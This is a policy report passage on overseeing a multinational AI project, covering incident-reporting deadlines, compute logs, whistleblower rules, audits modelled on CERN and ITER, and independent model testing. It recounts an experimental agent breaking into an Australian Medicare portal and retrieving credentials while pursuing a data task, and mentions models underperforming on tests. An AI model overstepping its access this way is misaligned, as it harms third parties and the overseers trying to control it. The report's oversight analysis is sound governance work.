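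The list of abilities is the most useful trigger because it is closest to the danger. It is also the easiest to evade, since a team can avoid having a result to report by not running the test. The treaty should therefore name the tests as well as the abilities, and the director should have to sign a statement every two weeks even when nothing has happened. Hastings-Woodhouse would also set the level for reporting an ability well below the level for stopping work, which would give the council time to meet.

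### Observers and seconded staff

A resident observer can learn things that no manager would put in a report, such as how much time a safety team had for a test or who lost the argument about it. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed inspectors at nuclear power plants for this reason, and it limits how long they stay at one plant so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. An observer at an AI laboratory would learn less from being on site because most of the work happens on servers, so access to the project's internal systems matters more than access to the building.

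In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, report incidents and check published figures, including the share of the company's research done by AI.

An observer's access is of limited use to sponsors if the observer can't report the findings to them. When the non-profit evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the report. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR could still publish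 its main conclusions and say which of them rested on redacted material. Those terms are fair for a document that competitors will read, but they would not suit governments that own the project, so the director of a joint project should be able to ask for cuts only in the public version.

Managers can also keep information from an observer without refusing any request. They can settle a question by private message before the meeting, or take three weeks to approve each request for data. Observers should log every late or refused request and send the log to all the sponsors, who would then see patterns that are not visible from a single request.

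Seconded staff are employees whom a sponsor state lends to the project. They know more than an observer because they do the work, and may notice that a test was too easy or that a colleague skipped half of it. But a government would have difficulty using them as informants. ITER forbids its staff to take instructions from governments, and under a similar rule a secondee who reported privately to a ministry could be in breach of contract. Colleagues who suspected a secondee of doing so would stop talking to them, and a manager could move them to unimportant work. The larger sponsors would probably also have most of the secondees. Secondment is a good way for a government to gain staff who understand frontier AI when they return, but sponsors shouldn't rely on it for information about the project.

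### Records of computing use

Software can record how long each training run uses chips. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies keep a log of each research job, recording the type of chip, the hours used, the person responsible, the code and data, and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started. Every two weeks, the company would publish how it had divided its computing between customers, research that makes models more capable, and other work. An outside auditor would check the figures. In one illustration, capabilities research takes 66 per cent of a company's computing normally and 20 per cent when the company has agreed to slow down.

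Computing once looked like a good measure of capability too. From 2020, researchers found that a model's errors in predicting text fell smoothly as the computing used to train it grew. Chips are also expensive, come from few manufacturers and use a lot of electricity, so outsiders can count them more easily than they can judge an algorithm. So governments wrote computing thresholds into their rules. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which his successor revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier developers, SB 53, uses the same figure to define a frontier model.

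The measure has since weakened. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms. California's definition, if it stands as enacted, excludes the models trained below that level. MacAskill's draft treaty sets its limit at 10^27 operations, which would let a member state use more than ten times as much computing as most of that year's Claude models needed before it had to ask permission.

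Even modest public computers are now large enough for a training run of 10^26 operations. A GPU common in 2024 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so such a run takes about 70 million GPU hours. The countries behind the European Future AI Initiative have pledged 100 million GPU hours a year. Their laboratory would lack Anthropic's methods, but its computing budget would no longer be small enough, by itself, to rule out its building a dangerous model.

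Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and software rewards success, weakens another measure, pretraining loss, which is the model's error in predicting text before this stage. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed that laboratories use pretraining loss to pace themselves. Kaplan replied with figures reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than all three but scored only 137. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

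LessWrong users disagree about how much the 10^26 figure matters. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it very bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying computing. Vladimir Nesov replied that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models to have used more. He may well be right. If so, a limit on computing could still delay the most dangerous abilities, though the sponsors would have to agree to lower it every year.

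The logs are still useful for finding unauthorised work. The main danger is computing that never enters them, such as chips rented under another name, or capability research that staff have labelled safety work. Dean and Larsen think extra checks could hold the error to about 6 per cent even if a company tried to cheat. If the example project spends 1 billion euros a year on computing at 2 euros per GPU hour, it gets 500 million hours. Six per cent of that is 30 million hours, more than two-fifths of what a run of 10^26 operations needs. A joint project has one advantage over a company, because a sponsor that contributes computing time has its own record of what its machines did. Inspectors should compare those records, and the electricity and rental bills, with the project's log.

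### The Medicare breach

Incident reports cover what has already gone wrong, and they are more useful the sooner they arrive. In June 2026 OpenAI was testing an experimental model as an agent, a system that carries out a task by itself with software tools. The company had asked it for government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the figure and broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Gibson (2026) reports in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* that, by OpenAI's account, the model ran commands, wrote files and retrieved internal files and credentials, but the company found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

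The breach of the Medicare portal took place on 18 June, American time. OpenAI's security staff had recorded it within 55 days, by 12 August, and the company emailed the Australian government 29 days later, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents a minister tabled in parliament to trace the email. OpenAI sent it to an address for tip-offs from the public, where officials first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after it arrived. The news site Bot Mutiny reports in *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026) that the agency responsible for the portal first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

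OpenAI had wanted to finish its investigation before giving a detailed account. In October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry and said the company had learnt that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that he also supported mandatory reporting. The government has since accepted a review's recommendation to consider "mandatory, time-bound" reports. *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (Reuters, 2026) describes the plan that followed.

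Early notices will contain mistakes. In its first email, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but it later said the model had retrieved some. An official relying on the email might have left the passwords unchanged. Such mistakes are a good reason to require prompt corrections but a weak reason to delay notices, because the agency could have started its own search in August.

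### A clock for incidents

California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. Counted from 12 August, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August and New York's on 15 August. Either law would have brought the news to Australia at least two weeks sooner if it had applied there, but neither would have shortened the 55 days before OpenAI noticed the incident.

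The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. In California, a loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so the company might have had no duty to report it.

A joint project needs a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than either state's, because its sponsors have to decide whether to stop the work. A 15-day deadline is longer than the 14-day halt that two sponsors might be entitled to order, and a thief could copy stolen weights to several countries before a 72-hour deadline passed. The countdown should start when any employee has reason to suspect an incident or an automatic monitor flags one. If it started only when managers had confirmed an incident, they could delay it by investigating slowly.

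| Time from first suspicion | What the project must provide | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | A call saying what may have happened and whether the system is still running | Duty officers of all seven sponsors and the inspectors |
| 24 hours | A written notice of what is known and unknown | The same, plus any outside government or company affected |
| 72 hours | A first analysis, with corrections to the notice | The same |
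| 15 days | A full account and the changes made | The same, with a public summary |

A one-hour limit is demanding but has a precedent. Hastings-Woodhouse describes CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 for urgent national security warnings. In its first year, it cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. An automated system later sent each message to all its recipients at once and gave it priority over less urgent traffic. Simultaneous delivery would matter even more among seven governments, since a host that heard first could prepare its version of events before the others knew. The project should send a test message every month to make sure that somebody answers.

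A rule requiring calls within the hour would soon become a nuisance if it covered every fault, so it could be limited to four events: a model reaches an outside computer without permission, someone may have copied the weights, a person or model has switched off monitoring, or a run has passed a hold point. Managers would then be tempted to classify serious events as minor, so inspectors should be able to read the full list of minor events. To catch incidents sooner, the project should also have to review its agents' logs within a week and report any backlog. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by searching billions of past runs, and it began that search only after its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face.

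### Staff who speak up

Employees can report some dangers that will never produce an incident or appear in a log. An engineer may know that a test was designed to be passed, or that a manager has stopped asking for bad news. But employees see only their own part of the work, and some complaints will be mistaken or spiteful. As AI agents take over more of the research, there will also be work that no employee has looked at closely. Management can suppress employee reports just by making people afraid.

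In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave few details. Korbak said that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. In a joint letter, the researchers said that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material with people at other companies. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety before the company's near-term interests.

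The public evidence doesn't show who is right. A laboratory with dangerous secrets has to be able to dismiss people who leak them, and an employee who sincerely cares about safety can still be careless with a document. But the researchers wrote that messages about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because staff who don't know what the offence was can't tell how to avoid it.

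A joint project could remove much of this uncertainty by naming people with whom staff may discuss anything. They would include the inspectors, the resident observers and a security-cleared officer from each sponsor, and no conversation with them could count as a breach of confidence. Leaks to anyone else would remain punishable. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a formal dissent channel in which every complaint must receive a decision. A representative would argue the case so that the complainant could stay anonymous. She also suggests protecting staff who had a "reasonable belief" that speaking would make a catastrophe less likely, without requiring them to prove a specific danger. This lower standard is sensible for AI because the evidence of danger may be a few strange test results.

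### What protects international staff

Employees of an international organisation usually can't challenge a dismissal in court, as an OpenAI employee can, because the organisation's immunity covers employment disputes. CERN, ITER and more than 50 other bodies have instead accepted the jurisdiction of the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour. The tribunal's judges can cancel a dismissal, order the organisation to take the employee back or award compensation, and their rulings can't be appealed.

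The tribunal is independent but slow. Employees must normally exhaust their employer's internal appeals first, then file within 90 days of the final decision. In April 2002 the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons dismissed its director-general, José Bustani, after a campaign by the United States, the largest contributor. In July 2003 the tribunal ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded him his lost pay and 50,000 euros in moral damages. By then his successor had been in office for about a year. If an AI engineer's case over a model took as long, the project would have replaced that model well before the ruling.

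ITER's staff have taken employment disputes to the tribunal, but it can examine only specific decisions affecting individual employees. It is poorly suited to broader complaints like that of Michel Claessens, ITER's former head of communications, who told a European Parliament committee in 2022 of a climate of fear among the staff. A manager who wants to get rid of a critic on a fixed-term contract can also wait for the contract to run out and cite the budget. Agency workers and contractors generally have no access to the tribunal.

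The founders of an AI project should accept the tribunal's jurisdiction and add faster protection. An independent officer could suspend a dismissal for up to six months if the employee had recently raised a safety concern. During that time, the employee would receive full pay but have no access to the weights. The project would have to prove that it had other reasons for the dismissal, and the same rule would cover contractors and decisions not to renew a contract. The host should also let foreign employees stay in the country while the case lasts, because they may lose their residence permits if they lose their jobs.

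### Who pays to be informed

Each sponsor would prefer that another pay for the observers and inspectors, as with the outside review of contracts. Suppose a year of inspection costs the example project's sponsors 20 million euros and prevents an expected loss of 100 million, which they would otherwise share in proportion to their contributions.

| Sponsor | Loss averted (€m) | Net gain if it pays alone (€m) | Share of a pooled cost (€m) | Net gain if all share the cost (€m) |
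|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (host) | 30 | 10 | 6.0 | 24.0 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 4.0 | 16.0 |
| C | 15 | −5 | 3.0 | 12.0 |
| D | 12 | −8 | 2.4 | 9.6 |
| E | 10 | −10 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| F | 8 | −12 | 1.6 | 6.4 |
| G | 5 | −15 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

State G gains 5 million euros from inspection and won't pay 20 million for it. State A gains 30 million, so it will pay even if nobody else does. The other six then avoid their share of the loss without paying, and G is 1 million better off than if it had contributed. But A is now the only informed sponsor. It already has the buildings and the police, and it can decide which findings the others hear about and when.

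The saving is worthwhile for G only if it trusts A. If A ignored or hid a serious finding, perhaps because the repair would cost its own firms their contracts, G would lose the 5 million that inspection was supposed to save. If G thinks the chance of this is above one in five, its expected gain falls below the 4 million it would get by sharing the cost. The same one-in-five threshold applies to B, C, D, E and F, because each would pay a fifth of what it stands to gain. Few finance ministries would trust a foreign government that much with a project of this kind.

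The remedy is a single inspectorate that all seven governments fund and that reports to all of them at the same time. It would cost 20 million euros a year, or 1 per cent of the project's annual budget. The founders should fix that share for the full five years so that neither the director nor a majority of governments could cut it in response to a critical report. The council should appoint inspectors from several countries for single terms, so that they don't have to worry about reappointment. A should welcome this arrangement because it raises A's net gain from 10 million to 24 million euros. If A still prefers to pay the full cost itself, the others should ask what it expects to get in return for the extra 14 million.

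Pooling inspections also carries a risk, because a weak chief inspector would mislead seven governments at once. Each sponsor should therefore keep the right to send its own experts at its own expense, provided they share their findings with the other sponsors. Sponsor G would seldom think its own visit worth the cost, but A or B might, and a chief inspector who knew that would have less reason to soften a report.

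## Auditing money and management

Inspectors who monitor training runs and model weights may not notice that the project is short of money or that its managers no longer believe their own timetable. The sponsors therefore need both financial and management auditors, because a project with accurate accounts can still be years behind schedule.

### Three kinds of audit

An accounts audit checks that the books are correct and that each payment was lawful. A value-for-money audit assesses whether the sponsors could have got the same result for less money. A management audit examines whether the people in charge, and how they make decisions, can deliver what they have promised.

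The ITER agreement, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, provides for both a financial audit and a management assessment. Article 17 creates a Financial Audit Board with one person from each of the seven members, each serving a three-year term that can be renewed once. The board also judges whether financial management has been sound, which covers part of value for money. Article 18 has the council appoint a management assessor every two years, with full access to staff, books and records. The board and the assessor report only to the council and may not take instructions from any government. But the council decides the scope of the management assessment, so it could leave out its own conduct, and neither article requires anyone to respond to the findings.

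The EU is stricter about replies when it audits its own share of ITER. Its agency for the project, Fusion for Energy, sends its accounts to the European Court of Auditors, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, according to the agency's *Final Annual Accounts* (2025). The agency answers the court's criticisms in writing, and the court lists each earlier criticism as open or closed. Parliament then votes on "discharge", its formal approval of how officials spent the money. EU Reporter's *MEPs refuse to sign off on budget for ITER nuclear fusion project* (2016) describes a unanimous committee vote against discharge for ITER because of cost overruns, delays and mismanagement. Refusing discharge recovers no money, but the same politicians help decide the next budget.

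A joint AI project could combine ITER's access rights with the EU's duty to reply:

| Audit | Who appoints the auditor | Who receives the report | Who must answer, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts, every year | The council, from the sponsors' national audit offices | All sponsors and their audit offices | The finance director, within 30 days |
| Value for money, on subjects the auditors choose | The same | The same, and the sponsors' parliaments | The director, within 60 days |
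| Management, every year | The council, from outside the project and the sponsors' ministries | All sponsors at the same time | The director and the council, each for its own failings, within 60 days |

### CERN's missing 850 million francs

In 1996 CERN's council gave the Large Hadron Collider a budget of 2.6 billion Swiss francs. It also cut the laboratory's general budget by 900 million francs and allowed no reserve for unexpected costs. The staff called the budget draconian at the time. In September 2001 the managers revealed that the collider would cost 850 million francs more than planned, a third of its original budget.

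CERN's managers, not an auditor, reported the overrun. After reviewing the cost of every part of the machine, they presented the new estimates to the Finance Committee in CERN's *LHC cost review* (2001). The contract for 1,232 superconducting magnets, the last major purchase, had also made the final bill clearer. The biggest items in the overrun were magnet assembly (180 million), unplanned magnet prototypes and outside contractors (150 million each) and a computing grid (120 million), according to Physics Today's *CERN Grapples with LHC Cost Hike* (2001).

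Luciano Maiani, the director-general, argued that only 480 million of this was for things in the original LHC budget, an overrun of about 18 per cent. The laboratory's general budget was supposed to cover the rest. His defence reveals much of the problem, because nobody has to total the costs that the collider's managers expect another budget to cover. The British delegate, Ian Halliday, asked, "How did they get into this without warning us earlier?" The question was fair, but the delegates had themselves approved a new kind of machine with no financial reserve.

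The council appointed a nine-member external review committee in December 2001. Robert Aymar, who then led the ITER design project, chaired it, and the members included a French finance ministry official and a physicist from Fermilab, an American accelerator laboratory. The council also froze 5 per cent of CERN's 2002 budget, or 53 million francs, as CERN Courier's *CERN reacts to increased LHC costs* (2002) reports. The council would decide how to release the money after seeing the managers' new plans.

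The committee had five months and held six meetings of two or three days each, while smaller groups questioned people at every level of the laboratory. In CERN Bulletin's *A view from outside*, Aymar said that the committee had also learnt from staff who approached it unofficially. He said the two root causes were that staff had wanted the physics and technology to be as perfect as possible and paid little attention to cost, and that from 1996 the laboratory had not given the collider enough priority over its other experiments. The final report found "serious weaknesses" in cost control, contract management and financial reporting, according to CERN Courier's *Committee affirms LHC as global priority* (2002).

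In June 2002 the council accepted the committee's roughly 20 recommendations. CERN (2002) announced that managers had until September to produce an action plan with a timetable, and that a separate group would plan how to introduce an independent audit committee. The council then released 33 million of the frozen francs. CERN paid for the overrun by cutting other research, delaying the collider's start to 2007 and spreading the payments until 2010. Much of the harm from the poor bookkeeping therefore fell on physicists who weren't responsible for it but whose experiments closed.

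Aymar became CERN's director-general in 2004. He may well have been the best candidate, but a reviewer who could get the top job has a reason to please the council and to be hard on the current director. An AI project should bar its management assessors from working for it for some years after their review.

### Measuring work as well as spending

CERN also adopted earned value management, a method that the US Department of Defense developed in 1967. *Earned Value Management* (Ferguson and Kissler, 2002) describes it as a way to show a project's real physical progress and true cost. Managers give each piece of work a planned cost, then compare the planned cost of the finished work with what they have spent.

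Suppose that after a year the example project has spent 2 billion euros, as planned, but has finished only work budgeted at 1.6 billion. An ordinary spending report would show it on budget. Earned value gives a cost performance index of 0.8 (1.6 ÷ 2). If the remaining work overruns at the same rate, the 10-billion-euro project will cost 12.5 billion (10 ÷ 0.8), and the council will know this four years before the money runs out.

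The method suits building a tunnel better than training a model, because half a tunnel is half the work, while a half-finished training run may be worth nothing if the model turns out badly. An AI project should therefore count a run as finished work only when the model has passed agreed tests. Otherwise, managers could improve the index just by using up computing time.

### ITER's 2013 assessment

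American officials told the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, that they had pressed for the biennial management assessment when negotiating the ITER agreement. They had reason to want one because each member builds its own parts of the reactor, so a badly run central office can raise every member's costs. A single member also has little say over that office.

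Bill Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, led the 2013 assessment. GAO's *Fusion Energy* (2014) summarises some of the findings. Senior managers had insisted on keeping the official schedule even after staff drew up more realistic ones, and staff could not openly challenge it. The council had not acted on many recommendations from a 2009 assessment because it relied on consensus and so put off hard decisions. Science (2014) adds that the organisation had too many managers, partly because the nationalities of its staff had to match the division of funding. The members' own agencies also sometimes went around the central managers and put pressure on them through council delegates.

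Madia's team made 11 recommendations and asked the council to adopt them all together, because in the past it had picked only a few. They included a faster change of director-general, fewer senior managers and a realistic schedule. Fusion Power Associates, an American group that promotes fusion research, also lists stronger systems engineering and a "nuclear safety culture".

The public heard almost none of this at first. The ITER Organization's press release *ITER Council takes important management and technical decisions* (2013) mentions that the council had received the assessment and would make a plan to improve "overall Project performance". In February 2014 the council accepted the conclusions at a special session and restricted the report to council members and a few senior managers. Its chair, Robert Iotti, told Science that outsiders unfamiliar with the ITER agreement might have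 taken the report to mean that the project was "a major failure". The New Yorker then obtained and published the executive summary, which warned that "the project is in a malaise and could drift out of control".

Iotti's worry was reasonable, because the United States had threatened more than once to withdraw its funding. But the legislators who vote on the money are the people who most need to know that a project could drift out of control. The report contained little that a rival could use, so the restriction mainly protected the project's reputation.

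By June 2014, ITER was carrying out all 11 recommendations and planned to cut the number of its senior managers by at least half, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). The council had accepted the findings before the leak, but the leak and a US senator's threat that spring to cut off the American contribution made the findings harder to ignore. An Indian team had raised many of the same problems in 2011 with much less effect.

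The reforms were also slow. Fusion for Energy's *2014-2015 Progress Report to the Council of the European Union* records that the council appointed a new director-general, Bernard Bigot, and endorsed an action plan in March 2015. That was about 17 months after the assessment and only three months before his predecessor's term was due to end. An AI project could train several generations of models in 17 months.

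### ITER's cost and schedule now

ITER needed another round of reforms within ten years. Pietro Barabaschi, the current director-general, says in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (2025) that the organisation had to adjust major contracts, repair key components and regain the regulator's trust. The current plan, Baseline 2024, replaces a first test of the reactor in 2025 with the start of research operation in 2034, or 2035 according to the European Court of Auditors. It also moves the end of the project from 2042 to 2059. The council endorsed this as a working plan but did not formally approve it.

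Nobody publishes a reliable total cost for the reactor. The original estimate was about 5 billion dollars. The EU's agency alone now expects to spend 25.8 billion euros on its obligations, up from 21.2 billion a year earlier. Dividing that by the EU's share of about 45 per cent would give a total of about 57 billion euros, but the other members' costs may be quite different. The EU's bill may rise again. Renouveau & Démocratie (2026), a trade union for EU staff, wrote in August that the European Commission was negotiating a "substantial additional financial contribution".

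Construction is going better. The organisation had installed six of the reactor's nine main sections by July 2026, the sixth almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). ITER Organization's *37th ITER Council Meeting* (2025) reports cost and schedule indices above 1.0 for 2024 and 2025, meaning work was slightly cheaper and faster than planned. These are real achievements, but they are measured against a plan that had just given the project about nine extra years.

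### How payment in kind hides cost

ITER's total cost is hard to find because its members contribute mostly reactor parts rather than money. They all want their industries to learn how to build a fusion reactor, so six of them make superconducting cable for its magnets. ITER credits each part at a value fixed in advance, in a virtual currency called the ITER unit of account. The member must deliver the part whatever it costs, and only that member knows how much it spent.

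The United States' credited share of construction has stayed at 9.09 per cent since 2006, but its expected costs have risen. Its Department of Energy expected in 2006 to spend 1.122 billion dollars. By 2013 the department's estimate was 3.915 billion, and internal reviewers thought 4 to 6.5 billion more likely. GAO attributed about 770 million dollars of the increase since 2008 to better knowledge of component costs, 681 million to larger reserves and 544 million to delays. American officials had believed in 2006 that the reactor's design was 80 to 90 per cent complete, but they later learnt that it was about 40 per cent complete.

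Even the member may not know its own costs. According to a European Parliament summary, the EU's agency had no system for regularly tracking cost changes in each contract when the Court of Auditors examined its 2013 accounts.

Suppose the example project's sponsors provide 60 per cent of its 10 billion euros in kind, as equipment and computing time, and receive a fixed credit of 6 billion. If supplying these costs 40 per cent more than the credit, the sponsors spend 8.4 billion on them. With the other 4 billion paid in cash, they spend 12.4 billion in total, while the project's books show 10 billion. The books are correct under the project's rules, so auditors checking the accounts would find nothing wrong.

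The extra 2.4 billion does not fall evenly if the larger sponsors provide most of the equipment:

| Sponsor | Cash (€bn) | In-kind credit (€bn) | Real cost of in-kind share (€bn) | Real total (€bn) | Share of real total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (host) | 0 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 33.9% |
| B | 0 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 22.6% |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 15.3% |
| D | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 9.7% |
| E | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 8.1% |
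| F | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 6.5% |
| G | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4.0% |
| All | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 12.4 | 100% |

A now pays more than a third of the cost but gets 30 per cent of the credit, so it may ask for more votes. But A's extra 1.2 billion probably went to its own companies, so the other sponsors could reply that A was subsidising its industry, and neither side can prove its case without the real figures.

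Fixed credits are still useful because sponsors would have no reason to spend carefully if the project credited whatever they spent. The project should keep them and require each sponsor's audit office to certify the actual cost every year. The project should also inspect what sponsors deliver, because a sponsor that has to cover its own overruns may cut quality to save money.

### Auditing secret work

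Some of an AI project's spending, such as contracts for guarding the weights, will be secret. NATO has long experience of auditing secret, jointly funded work. The North Atlantic Council appoints the six members of NATO's International Board of Auditors for non-renewable four-year terms. They usually come from national audit offices or government posts with audit experience, and they report only to the council. The board examines the accounts and performance of NATO's agencies and checks spending on shared military facilities such as airfields and communication networks.

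For decades, NATO kept the board's reports within the alliance and its member governments, even when they contained nothing classified. The Netherlands Court of Audit pressed for publication, and allied leaders at the 2014 Wales summit called for more transparency in how NATO managed its money. NATO has since published many of the reports. But the council decides on publication by consensus, so one government can block publication of an embarrassing report.

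An AI project should reverse that rule. The auditors would publish each report after 60 days. A sponsor could ask them to remove passages for security reasons but could not block the whole report. The sponsors' audit offices would still receive the full text. If a report was too sensitive to publish at all, the public should at least learn the auditors' overall opinion, the amount of money involved and the number of recommendations still open.

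Auditors of secret work also have to look beyond invoices, because a bidder that wins a contract with inside information can still submit invoices that are all in order. In May 2025, Belgian and Dutch authorities detained several people in an investigation into whether staff of NATO's procurement agency had passed information to arms companies seeking contracts.

### Computing time, partners and salaries

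Donated computing time, like a donated reactor part, can hide a cost, but it can also hide a shortfall in a state's contribution. Suppose state E contributes its whole 1 billion euro share as 500 million GPU hours, spread evenly over five years and credited at 2 euros an hour. If the market price starts at 2 euros and falls by 20 per cent a year, the hours will be worth only about 672 million euros in total when delivered, and the project could have bought the same computing for about a third less. The council should reset the credit every year, and the auditors should count only usable hours, because ten thousand chips that are free only at night, or spread over five sites, may be of little use for a large training run.

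Auditors first need to know what each sponsor has delivered. The European Court of Auditors found that the EU's cybersecurity centre had not disclosed members' total contributions from before it became financially independent in 2024, and had not compared all contributions with its targets. SwissCore's *Assessment of European Joint Undertakings* reports that the auditors also wanted the EU's joint supercomputing body to do better at securing what private partners owed. The European Future AI Initiative, whose plans depend on public computing time and private money, could easily run into both problems.

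Another problem is that private partners may be selling to the project they fund. A chipmaker could donate chips worth 100 million euros at list price, which a large customer would never pay, and then win a contract for 500 million more. Some people close to the LHC believed that its magnet makers had inflated their prices, and those firms weren't even partners. The auditors should be able to see what a partner charges other customers, and no partner should have a say in awarding a contract it wants.

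Until 2002 CERN left staff salaries out of its cost calculations. Physics Today's *Recipe for LHC Success* (2002) quotes Aymar's warning that this can "induce the wrong decisions". If a job needs 3 million euros of materials and 4 million of staff time, a contractor's offer of 5 million looks expensive when only materials are counted, but it is cheaper than the true cost of 7 million. An AI project could make the same mistake by treating engineers lent by its sponsors as free, when they may be among its most expensive staff.

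### Safety money that nobody spends

In a safety budget, underspending is a greater danger than overspending, though it attracts less attention. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of very capable AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, that the team had never received that much and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

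Suppose the example project budgets 200 million euros a year for safety and spends 90 million. Its director may have a good excuse, such as a shortage of qualified people. But at 2 euros per GPU hour, the unspent 110 million would buy 55 million hours, almost four-fifths of what a training run of 10^26 operations needs. The temptation to use safety resources for training is greatest when a run is late and the safety team's chips are idle.

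The council should forbid the director to move safety money to other work without the council's consent. Unspent safety money should carry over to the next year's safety budget. The auditors should report quarterly on what the safety teams were promised, what they asked for and what they received, in computing hours and staff as well as euros. They should also interview the teams, since a manager can make the amounts requested and received match by telling staff not to ask for more.

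### Signs of a failing audit

A council can often tell that its audits aren't working without reading the accounts:

- The same criticism keeps coming back. The European Court of Auditors first raised the ITER agency's handling of outside contractors in its 2019 audit, and the matter was still open in 2025.
- The auditors approve the accounts while the forecast is plainly out of date. The EU agency's 2023 cost estimate still used milestones and cost assumptions from 2016.
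- Risks that everybody discusses are missing from the official list. The court found that the agency's risk register did not adequately show that France's permit for the reactor, which requires it to operate by April 2037, might expire first.
- Public statements praise progress but leave out the cost. ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026) welcomes "significant progress" and gives no figure for the total.
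- Sponsors keep their own reviews to themselves. Fusion Power Associates complained in 2014 that the US energy department had consistently refused to show American fusion researchers its reviews of ITER's costs.
- The auditors have never surprised the council, or the managers always know in advance which contracts they will examine.

One of these may have an innocent explanation. If several appear together, the council can do what CERN's did and hold back 5 per cent of the annual budget, which in the example project is 100 million euros, until the director has answered the auditors. It should exempt the safety and security budgets so that the director cannot cut those first.

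## Testing the AI system independently of its builders

Auditors can confirm that the safety teams received their money and computing time, but they can't tell the council whether the resulting model is safe to use. That requires testing the model, and its builders should not be the only ones who test it, because they work to a deadline and tend to look for the faults they have already thought of.

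### From the safety case to the council

The builder should start the process by submitting a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Hastings-Woodhouse takes the idea from industries such as nuclear power, where a developer must show that a design is safe before anyone may operate it. In her plan for a project run by the US government, the technical teams would need a safety case before training, between its main stages, before staff start using the model, and before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing.

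Suppose the example project wants its own engineers to use a new model to write code. Its safety case might rest on the claims that the model keeps to its assigned task and that monitoring software would catch it within minutes if it didn't. The project would need a separate safety case to sell the model to the public, because members of the public will try things that the engineers don't.

Outside evaluators would read the case, identify the claims that matter most and have the least evidence, and choose their own tests. The builder should not see those tests beforehand, since it could train the model to pass them, even by accident. The evaluators also need the right to test for dangers that the case leaves out, because the builder may not have noticed them. They should send their report to all seven sponsors on the same day. The builder could attach a reply and point out factual errors,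 but it could not cut passages, which Anthropic could do with METR's review. If the system failed a test, the hold point would stay closed until the council had dealt with the failure.

Hastings-Woodhouse admits that nobody can yet write a complete safety case for models far more advanced than today's, and concludes that a project insisting on one will probably have to pause. A council could sometimes avoid a full pause by approving a use narrow enough for the evidence to support. For example, it might let 50 engineers use the model for a month on computers with no outside connection, and require a new safety case before anyone connected it to anything else.

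### What each level of access can establish

An evaluator who can only question a model can prove it has a dangerous ability by getting it to show that ability. A failed attempt proves much less, because the model may have refused, misunderstood the task or underperformed. Deeper access lets the evaluator tell these explanations apart.

| Access | What it can establish | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
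| Questions and answers only | That the model can do something dangerous, or sometimes misbehaves | Whether it has abilities that the tests failed to bring out |
| Internal states and weights | Whether a refusal reflects a safeguard or a lack of ability, and whether the model's reasoning fits its answers | Why training produced the behaviour |
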